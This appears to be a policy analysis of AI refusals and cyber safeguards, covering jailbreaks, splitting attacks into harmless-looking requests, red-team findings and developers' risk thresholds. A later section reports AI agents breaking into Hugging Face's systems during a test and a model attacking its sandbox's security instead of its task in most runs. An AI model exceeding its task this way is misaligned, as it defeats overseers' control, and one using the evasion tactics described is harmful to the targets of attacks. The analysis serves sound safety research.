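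Access limits benefit the world as a whole mainly by giving defenders time to repair flaws. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and once a flaw is repaired, a later, unrestricted model can't exploit it on an updated system. But Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, so a longer head start helps only if software makers can complete the repairs and users install them.

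## What can refusals still contribute?

When a developer releases a capable model to the public, refusals are the first safeguard most attackers meet. Refusals alone can't justify a claim that the model is safe, but they deter some attackers and slow others, and the developer can try to measure how much.

### Whom refusals hinder

Attackers with little skill will probably ask outright for what they want or copy a jailbreak from the internet, and neither is likely to work on the best-protected models. One of Anthropic's outside testers sent Claude Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about attack planning, exploit development and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The test covered all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the model's own refusals contributed. Turning away casual attackers also leaves a developer's investigators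 more time for serious ones.

Refusals also hinder careful attackers, because some models now judge a conversation as a whole. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time. Claude Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. 10a Labs, a testing company, found that classifiers like those on Fable 5 also detected the pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together. An attacker can spread the pieces across conversations, but must then do more of the planning.

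Refusals can also help monitors find malicious accounts. In the earlier example of a monitored service, 100 of a million accounts were malicious. Suppose that half of those collect at least five refusals for exploit work in a week, and that one in a thousand legitimate accounts does the same. Of the roughly 1,050 accounts flagged this way, about 1 in 21 would be malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all accounts. That probability is too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify a closer look. This method would miss a campaign split so well that the model refuses none of its pieces.

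When an account looks suspicious, the developer can make refusals stricter for it. The stricter boundary that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard boundary allows. This hinders splitting a task into acceptable pieces more directly than better resistance to jailbreaks does, because the model accepts fewer of the pieces. Imposing the stricter boundary on everyone would shut out most defenders. Limiting it to suspicious accounts avoids this, but a defender who is wrongly suspected still loses much of the model's usefulness.

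### Does friction count for less in cyber work?

For biological weapons, OpenAI openly relies on friction. It is less worried about a single answer getting past one safeguard because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Refusals, blocks and bans would keep interrupting that work.

An attacker who needs many answers is much less likely to get them all than one who needs only a few. As a made-up example, suppose each disallowed answer carries a 10% risk that the developer notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. An attacker who needs 20 answers then has about a 12% chance of getting them all, compared with 81% for one who needs two.

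A cyber attacker may be closer to the second case. An exploit is code, so the attacker can test it immediately on their own machine and copy it freely. A laboratory protocol, by contrast, has to be carried out by someone who may never have done anything similar, and OpenAI thinks the lack of practical knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices. In its cyber threat model, OpenAI tracks even narrow failures that enable one important step.

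Refusal and inability differ much less for an intrusion than for a new exploit, because attackers inside a network have to respond to what they find there. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers returned to Claude thousands of times, so repeated refusals could have slowed it considerably.

Friction may also protect less in biology than OpenAI's reasoning suggests. OpenAI presents the need for repeated help as a hypothesis and applies it to its High level, where the typical attacker is a novice working with a known pathogen. It is preparing further safeguards for the Critical level, where an expert tries to develop a new one. In the 2025 comparison of split and direct requests, splitting also helped attackers more on biology questions than on cyber questions. Splitting an attack into 20 questions helps little if the model refuses all 20, but a great deal if 18 of them look harmless.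 The protection from friction therefore depends on how many of the answers an attacker needs are ones the model would refuse to give, and this number varies within both fields.

### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use friction to support a claim about risk. In their example, the unprotected model can do serious harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. The developer instead argues, in four steps, that with safeguards in place the model adds less than some limit T to the harm expected each year.

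1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need from the model.
2. A red team tries to get those requests fulfilled. For each tester, the developer plots the number fulfilled against the time spent, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). A separate team measures how long an attacker needs to recover from a ban, and the developer adds that time.
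3. An uplift model converts the delay into expected harm.
4. The developer compares the result with T. It releases the model only if the result is lower, keeps testing afterwards, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the risk reaches the limit.

The uplift model calculates the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce p(t) by delaying the attacker.

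The next table gives a simplified example with invented numbers. A hundred people make an attempt each year, and the safeguards make any given amount of progress take three times as long.

| People | Weeks each will spend | Chance of success with no model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0% | 2% | about 0% |
| 30 | 12 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 36 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
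| Expected successes per year | | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

If each success causes $10 million of damage, the unprotected model adds $64 million of damage a year and the protected one adds $8 million. With an annual limit of $10 million, the developer could release the protected model. The safeguards stop the 60 least persistent people almost completely, as the case for friction predicts.

Now suppose the ten most persistent people learn to split up the work so well that the safeguards no longer delay them. Their chance of success returns to 30%, the expected number of successes rises to 3.6, and the model adds $28 million a year. The claim fails even though the safeguards still work as before on the other 90.

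#### Where splitting enters the calculation

The measured delay can reflect splitting, because testers may break a request into parts, use other AI models and combine passages from any number of conversations. But testers get credit only for fulfilling requests on the experts' list, so the measured delay doesn't apply to an attacker who reaches the same harm by an unlisted route. Clymer and colleagues recognise that a representative list is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, on the assumption that someone who can't get help with those can't get help with the others. This standard is demanding for cyber misuse, because the tasks closest to harmless work are often ones the developer wants the model to do.

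The uplift model also describes a particular kind of attacker, a novice who has less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on an attempt, and gains little from extra requests beyond a fixed number per day. A criminal group that uses an AI model to attack hundreds of companies at once doesn't fit this description. The developer must also claim that its AI model adds no serious risk except by helping novices along one particular pathway. OpenAI couldn't claim this about Astra, since its cyber threat model includes well-resourced attackers.

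Another difficulty is that fast attacks could do harm before a developer responds. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every request. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responds within one month acts in time. They warn that a month would be too slow if attackers could do large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Astra took 41 hours in total to produce its browser exploit, far less than a month.

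Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still more useful than a refusal rate alone, because the developer must state who the attackers are, how long they will persist and how much harm is acceptable, and critics can then challenge each assumption.

### Layers with the same blind spot

Developers usually answer doubts about refusals by pointing to their other safeguards. Suppose that refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

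But suppose that 5% of harmful requests are pieces of well-split campaigns, and that these pieces look harmless to all three safeguards. Each safeguard could miss all of these pieces and about 5.3% of the other harmful requests, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. Together, the three would then let through about 5% of harmful requests, fifty times as many as the simple calculation predicts, and nearly all of them would be pieces of split campaigns.

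Adding a fourth safeguard of the same type would hardly change this total. A safeguard that caught half of the split pieces and nothing else would cut it in half. But an ordinary refusal test contains no split pieces, so this safeguard would look useless there, while the three original ones would look excellent.

Safeguards that examine single exchanges share this weakness because they work from the same evidence. The model and the request classifier read the request, the answer classifier reads the reply, and a classifier that reads the model's activations has only what the model computes from that text. If nothing in the exchange reveals the attacker's purpose, better training won't help any of them detect it.

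OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This should help with errors that come from training, such as when an unusual wording misleads one system but not the other. Separate training can't supply missing information, which has to come from other evidence, such as the account's history or the user's identity. OpenAI reports that it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations.

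It is also doubtful that layers fail independently against jailbreaks. Attackers keep trying variations rather than sending random requests, and they reuse whatever gets past every layer, so multiplying the layers' average miss rates can greatly understate the risk. To measure that risk, a developer has to attack the complete system.

### What is left after a jailbreak

A jailbreak that overcomes a refusal may also make the model worse at the task. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber jailbreaks in two stages. It first checks whether the jailbreak unlocks behaviour that its policy forbids. If so, it runs the jailbroken model on part of ExploitBench, and then on the whole benchmark, to see how much of the model's ability remains.

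Suppose that a model's score on an exploit-building test is 100% without safeguards and 15% under a jailbreak. A refusal test would record a failure, but the attacker would get only a small part of the model's ability to build exploits. The score under a jailbreak is therefore much more informative about harm than a refusal rate. However, it doesn't cover campaigns that need no exploit, and a jailbreak with a low score could still provide the one step that an attacker lacks.

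OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together in this way. Neither the known jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit. But automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added defences against them.

One measured portion of this automated testing used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. That figure covers the model under test but not the models that attacked it, so the full effort was larger. The attackers also found jailbreaks more easily because they could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't.

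The number is impressive as evidence of diligence but hard to interpret as evidence of safety, because OpenAI doesn't report how much computing each successful search took. If the first new jailbreak appeared after 100 GPU-hours, a determined criminal could afford a similar search, but few could if it took 100,000. Clymer and colleagues' calculation requires the effort per success, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

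### When testers find nothing

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had experience with earlier OpenAI models and, unlike ordinary users, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Their failure is good evidence that a qualifying jailbreak was hard to find in the time they had.

The failure of four teams to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. If each comparable team had the same independent chance of finding one, four failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 53%. Far more people can attack a model after its release, and they can keep trying for months. OpenAI itself expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type.

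The result also depends on what counts as a success. A jailbreak might not qualify if it helped with only part of an exploit, or if it was useful only for a campaign that relied on stolen passwords. The test leaves out campaigns split into permitted requests, because these need no jailbreak.

Large numbers of attempts can also be misleading. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 or so attempts in its public contest represent roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or only 36 seconds per attempt. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic cautions that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks, and that the private contest was short and had entry requirements that reduced the number of attempts. Real attackers wouldn't face these limits.

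Results like these still help a safety case if the developer presents them as evidence of the minimum effort an attacker would need. For example, a finding that four experienced teams failed under specified conditions supports a claim that casual attackers will fail. A claim about a state or a large criminal group would need testers with comparable time, skill and resources.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

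People can also disagree about whether a test has found anything. Soon after Fable 5's release, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Whether this case belongs in a simple count of jailbreaks depends on who was right.

Anthropic is working with industry partners to develop a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft, proposed in the same 2026 account that sorts cyber requests into four bands, scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

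| Criterion | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, compared with the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

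The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

This is much better than counting refusals because it measures what the attacker gains. The bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon reported in June would probably score low on capability gain, since much weaker models could find the same flaws. As in the Log4Shell example, the score can also fall as other tools improve.

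The scale works less well for a jailbreak that provides only one difficult step. Such a jailbreak could score zero for breadth and still make a whole campaign possible. Assessors can raise the level when a particular output is dangerous enough, or when several jailbreaks are much worse in combination. But this depends on their judgement, and they may not know what else the attacker has. A campaign that uses only permitted requests gets no score, because nobody has bypassed anything.

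When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reported no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak. If "critical" refers to the top level of this scale, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks one level lower, which could still be serious. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The proposed system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would let outsiders compare developers' claims if the developers also disclosed how hard they looked for jailbreaks.

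The most direct comparison so far of how much refusals hinder attackers is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. It describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300.

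An attacker can choose among these models. If one that is cheap to break is good enough for the task, strong refusals in other models add at most $300 to the cost of the attack. They add much more when the attacker needs an ability that only the well-protected models have, so the value of a developer's refusals depends partly on how much more capable its model is than the ones that are cheap to break.

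## How have OpenAI's cyber thresholds treated refusals?

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI does not count a model's refusals when it classifies how dangerous the model's cyber skills are. It considers refusals only afterwards, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The framework sets the company's capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

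The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In a separate document about its legal duties, issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. Its September documents on GPT-6 Astra use version 2's definitions and mention no newer version.

### High and Critical

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
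|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Meet its High standard for security, and for safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | With tools, find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or devise and carry out novel attacks from end to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development as well as before release, and halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard for them |

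Both definitions describe ability. To measure what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses the test tasks, at its most capable settings and with the best available agent software. It also counts any remaining refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Refusals therefore can't lower a model's class. Astra resisted more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts than GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, yet it is the only one of the three classed as Critical.

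OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. In version 2 it calls that approach "flawed" and says it will assess each safeguard separately. Under the old method, a model could fail a test by refusing to take it and then help with the same work once an attacker had reworded or split the request. But separate assessments don't show what an attacker can still do against all the safeguards at once. OpenAI partly addressed this gap with Astra by checking whether jailbreaks led to working exploits while the safeguards were on.

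### Where refusals count

A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company suggests three claims that could support a release despite the danger from malicious users:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous capability out of the model, for example because it refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks.
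- Usage monitoring: OpenAI can stop or catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm.

One of these claims can be enough for a given route to harm, so OpenAI could in principle rely on refusals alone for some routes. The robustness claim is broad enough to cover task decomposition as well as jailbreaks, since either can give an attacker the capability. Most of the evidence that OpenAI suggests for the claim is narrower: jailbreak benchmarks, public bounties, and the number of jailbreaks it finds in use. Red-teaming, which OpenAI also suggests, is the only kind that could test task decomposition, and only if the testers try it.

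### How precise is "sufficiently minimize"?

OpenAI gives no number for the risk it would accept. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers the model's ability, the threat model, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group then advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who decides and may accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, although the board can reverse the decision.

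OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the High standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous level of capability. The post calls the suggested safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

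This criticism is largely right. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to state a limit on expected harm, which critics can dispute. OpenAI requires itself to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but it publishes few of these thresholds. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it required the classifier that recognises cyber topics to catch at least 90% of such content. For Astra, it reports refusal scores without saying what score would have been too low.

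*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) goes further, concluding that the policy guarantees no mitigation, partly because the chief executive can release dangerous models unilaterally. It bases this on an analysis of whether the policy demands, requests, encourages or merely allows each practice. OpenAI's rules support this reading of the chief executive's powers. The paper also criticises the policy for encouraging the release of models with "Medium" capabilities. This criticism is weaker, because version 2 no longer uses a Medium level, and the paper's example, the persuasion skills of OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024.

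OpenAI may also lower its safeguard standard if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

A precise numerical limit might mislead, because nobody can reliably convert a refusal score into the probability of a catastrophic attack. But without one, outsiders can learn what "sufficiently" means only from OpenAI's decisions and the reasons it gives for them.

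### From inability to High

In April 2025, OpenAI could still rely on inability, writing that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. By December, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cyber capability.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Upcoming models | Plan as though each could be High |
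| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treat as High, the first model in that class |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Apply High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 family | Treat as High but not Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra | Release |

The entries for March and July come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

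The December plan described High differently from the policy it cited. OpenAI wrote that a High model could either build working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first is close to the policy's definition of Critical. The second requires only assistance, while the policy's examples of High involve automation. Someone who read only the December plan would have placed the boundary between High and Critical too high for exploits.

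GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below OpenAI's High threshold because its operations weren't consistent enough, though the company expected models to cross the threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It found and exploited flaws in web applications 90% of the time and completed 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The third test was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises.

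OpenAI called success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks had no active defenders, for example, and the model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. The company treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out that level of ability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, less cautiously called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

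The cautious rule is better. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer that waited for proof of danger might add safeguards too late. Under this rule, OpenAI needs safeguards as soon as it no longer has evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

### What was sufficient in February

The GPT-5.3-Codex card gives the clearest public indication of how much risk OpenAI will accept. Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks to get past the safety reasoner and found six that worked completely, about one every 230 hours. The AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. The jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI noted that more skilled teams tended to succeed faster.

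OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would fix the weaknesses its red teams had found. It did not take "sufficiently minimize" to require a model that nobody could jailbreak. It gave three reasons for considering the risk of unknown universal jailbreaks sufficiently minimized: they would be hard to discover, people who used them would still face monitoring and enforcement, and the company expected to find and fix any that became public.

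None of the three reasons covers an attacker who doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI listed this among the remaining risks as "Mosaic decomposition risk (under-studied)". Someone might get help with a complex campaign by splitting it into smaller steps that OpenAI's rules classed as low-risk. OpenAI didn't estimate how much this would help or explain why the risk was small enough to accept. In the same card, it concluded that serious cyber risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns". It had therefore accepted the central premise of the argument from task decomposition before it had a public answer to that argument.

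### Astra and the Critical rule

In July, OpenAI placed the GPT-5.6 models below Critical because they couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. This is an argument from inability, applied to a higher threshold. It failed within a month for the next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. The company tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

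As the policy is worded, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model needs. OpenAI slowed development but didn't stop it completely. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models. At that point, the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August and released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning.

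Whether this complied with the policy depends on what counts as a specified standard. OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements and stopped work that failed to meet them. But its published examples of sufficient safeguards cover only the High level, and the Astra card doesn't set out a separate Critical standard for misuse. In version 2, OpenAI also said it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it still described that update as a future step.

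OpenAI's safeguards became stricter. In February, logged-in users could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and had to verify their identity only if they often used them for high-risk work. By July, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Astra's default safeguards block nearly all proof-of-concept exploit work. OpenAI evidently requires more of its safeguards at Critical than it did when it first treated a model as High, but outsiders can't tell how much more it considers necessary.

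### What put Astra at Critical

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own tests on real, hardened software. In the browser test, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an exploit that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. OpenAI has not named either product because some systems may still be vulnerable.

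Other tests showed a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench: exploiting software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |

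Irregular ran the first two. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included finding zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires exploits in "many hardened" systems. The two sets of tests may have used different targets, allowed different amounts of time and computing, or defined "hardened" differently, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the results differ. The operating-system exploit also works only for someone who already has an account on the machine. The evidence that Astra can attack some hardened systems is strong, but OpenAI had to use judgement to conclude that it can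 attack many. OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion, even though this delayed its own model.

OpenAI doesn't state which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. Its summary describes Astra finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the condition on exploits. It reports no test in which Astra carried out a whole campaign against a hardened organisation with active defenders. Astra therefore probably reached Critical by building exploits, where refusals offer the most protection, but the safeguards also have to cover campaigns.

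### Does the evidence match the threat model?

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level". It warns that attackers can build a harmful operation out of "individually permissible steps", which they may spread over several sessions, accounts, products or tools. This tactic, known as task decomposition, was treated as an under-studied residual risk in February, but by September it was part of the main threat model. For each of its catastrophic scenarios, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build reliable exploits, connect the steps and sustain an intrusion. It considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups.

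The published evidence mostly concerns smaller units.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reports for cyber | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Safety scores of 0.970 on real chats and 0.992 and 0.997 on two kinds of simulated agent work, out of 1; refusal rates on jailbreak prompts | Conversations, agent sessions and requests |
| Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts | A description but no score | Nothing |
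| Misuse monitor | Performance on difficult examples | Conversations |
| Jailbreak tests with safeguards on | Whether jailbreaks lead to working exploits | Exploit-building tasks |
| Account enforcement | The warning signs and possible penalties | Nothing |
| Trusted access | How many security tasks verified users can complete | Tasks, but not how well vetting excludes attackers |

None of this evidence measures how much of a campaign an attacker could complete. The refusal scores are a particularly poor measure of the change in danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, scored 0.983, 0.998 and 0.985 on the same three sets, so the scores barely changed from one model to the next, although the classification rose from High to Critical.

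The jailbreak tests come closest because building an exploit takes many steps and the testers had to get past the safeguards together. However, the tests don't cover campaigns made up of permitted steps.

In its own policy, OpenAI suggests measurements that would help fill this gap, including how many accounts a red team can create without detection, how quickly human reviewers detect and respond to abuse, and how long a newly discovered jailbreak takes to fix. The Astra card gives no figures for any of these. Such figures would show how long an attacker might keep working, though even together they wouldn't test a whole campaign.

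#### The unpublished report

OpenAI may have better evidence than it has released. Its public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the decision to release the model. According to the policy, such a report should match each route to severe harm with safeguards, give evidence of how well they work, assess the remaining risk and note any limitations. The report could include a test of split campaigns, but outsiders can't check.

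OpenAI says it leaves out some details, including ones that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold detection rules and working jailbreaks, but a weaker one to withhold a summary figure, such as the share of simulated campaigns that red teams finished before OpenAI stopped them. OpenAI could also let outsiders examine the evidence in confidence. It showed its secret biology scenarios to selected third parties for feedback, but the card mentions no similar step for the cyber scenarios.

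OpenAI's card for Astra says less about remaining risks than its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which lists them, including decomposition, and gives reasons for accepting the risk of jailbreaks. The Astra card has no comparable list. It names split campaigns as a threat and reports that OpenAI's leaders found the safeguards sufficient, but it doesn't say how large they thought the remaining risk from such campaigns was.

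### When nobody asks for the harm

OpenAI's threat model also covers harmful acts that Astra might take without being asked, such as breaking into a live system while working on something else. To guard against these, the model has to stay within its instructions, and a monitor has to stop it quickly if it doesn't. Training the model to refuse malicious users doesn't address this risk, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

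Before OpenAI classified Astra, agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI didn't find out about the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, which suggests they weren't fully in force during the test. Capability tests need models that rarely refuse, so testers have to rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

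In February, OpenAI interpreted its policy as requiring safeguards against a misaligned High model in internal use only if the model could also work independently over long periods. It admitted that the policy's wording was ambiguous, and it lacked robust tests of a model's ability to work this way. For Astra, it now monitors all internal work that involves tools and requires alignment tests before wide internal use.

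OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried such an attack. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings.

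## How have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others treated refusals?

Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no formal cyber threshold in 2025 and still had none in July 2026. Anthropic nevertheless put stricter cyber safeguards on its strongest public models than on earlier ones. Because it did this largely by choice, outsiders have few published rules for judging the safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta do have cyber thresholds, defined by harm or by the kind of attack.

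### Cyber in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) works much like OpenAI's framework. It pairs each capability threshold with safeguards that Anthropic must have before releasing a model that reaches it. The lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below this level, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold, and the safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Because the threshold concerns ability, refusals matter only when Anthropic judges the safeguards.

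Anthropic's policy doesn't pair a capability threshold with required safeguards for cyber. "Cyber Operations" is instead the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that need investigation and may need stronger safeguards. The entry covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and considering tiered access or phased releases, but it didn't commit to holding back a model that had this ability.

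Anthropic's reason was that it couldn't yet tell where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require. It also thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, because defenders could use the same skills. It had argued the opposite for the weapons threshold, saying that many more people could cause this kind of damage and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement" in defence.

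The distinction is sound, because defenders gain more from cyber skills than from knowledge of weapons. But it is a better reason to choose the threshold carefully than to have none. A rule could have let defenders use the dangerous skills while still requiring safeguards for everyone else, which is roughly what Anthropic did a year later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the cyber entry. Its four thresholds cover production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of new ones, opportunities for AI systems to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly on safety, and that one company might be unable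 to meet the highest requirements alone. It didn't explain why it had dropped cyber.

One possible explanation is the policy's definition of catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 concentrates on the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legally defined risks to separate compliance documents. Serious cyber attacks would mostly fall short of that level of harm, though some of the worst cases OpenAI considers, such as a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, might reach it.

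In the rewrite, Anthropic also began listing its own plans for each threshold separately from what it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to do alone. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its model.

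This is a claim about outcomes, which is what a safety case needs. It covers attackers who split up a task as well as those who find a jailbreak, because either could become more likely to succeed. The evidence Anthropic expects is narrower and mostly concerns whether attackers can reliably use jailbreaks to get past the safeguards. Even so, a developer that applied this standard to cyber attacks couldn't meet it with a refusal rate.

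The even broader recommendation for automated research is that no user, even one backed by a leading state, should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind, including through a cyber attack. But it applies only once AI can replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work, and a model could become very good at breaking into computers long before then.

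Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps thresholds in the same four areas. The changes Anthropic lists for the versions in between don't concern cyber either.

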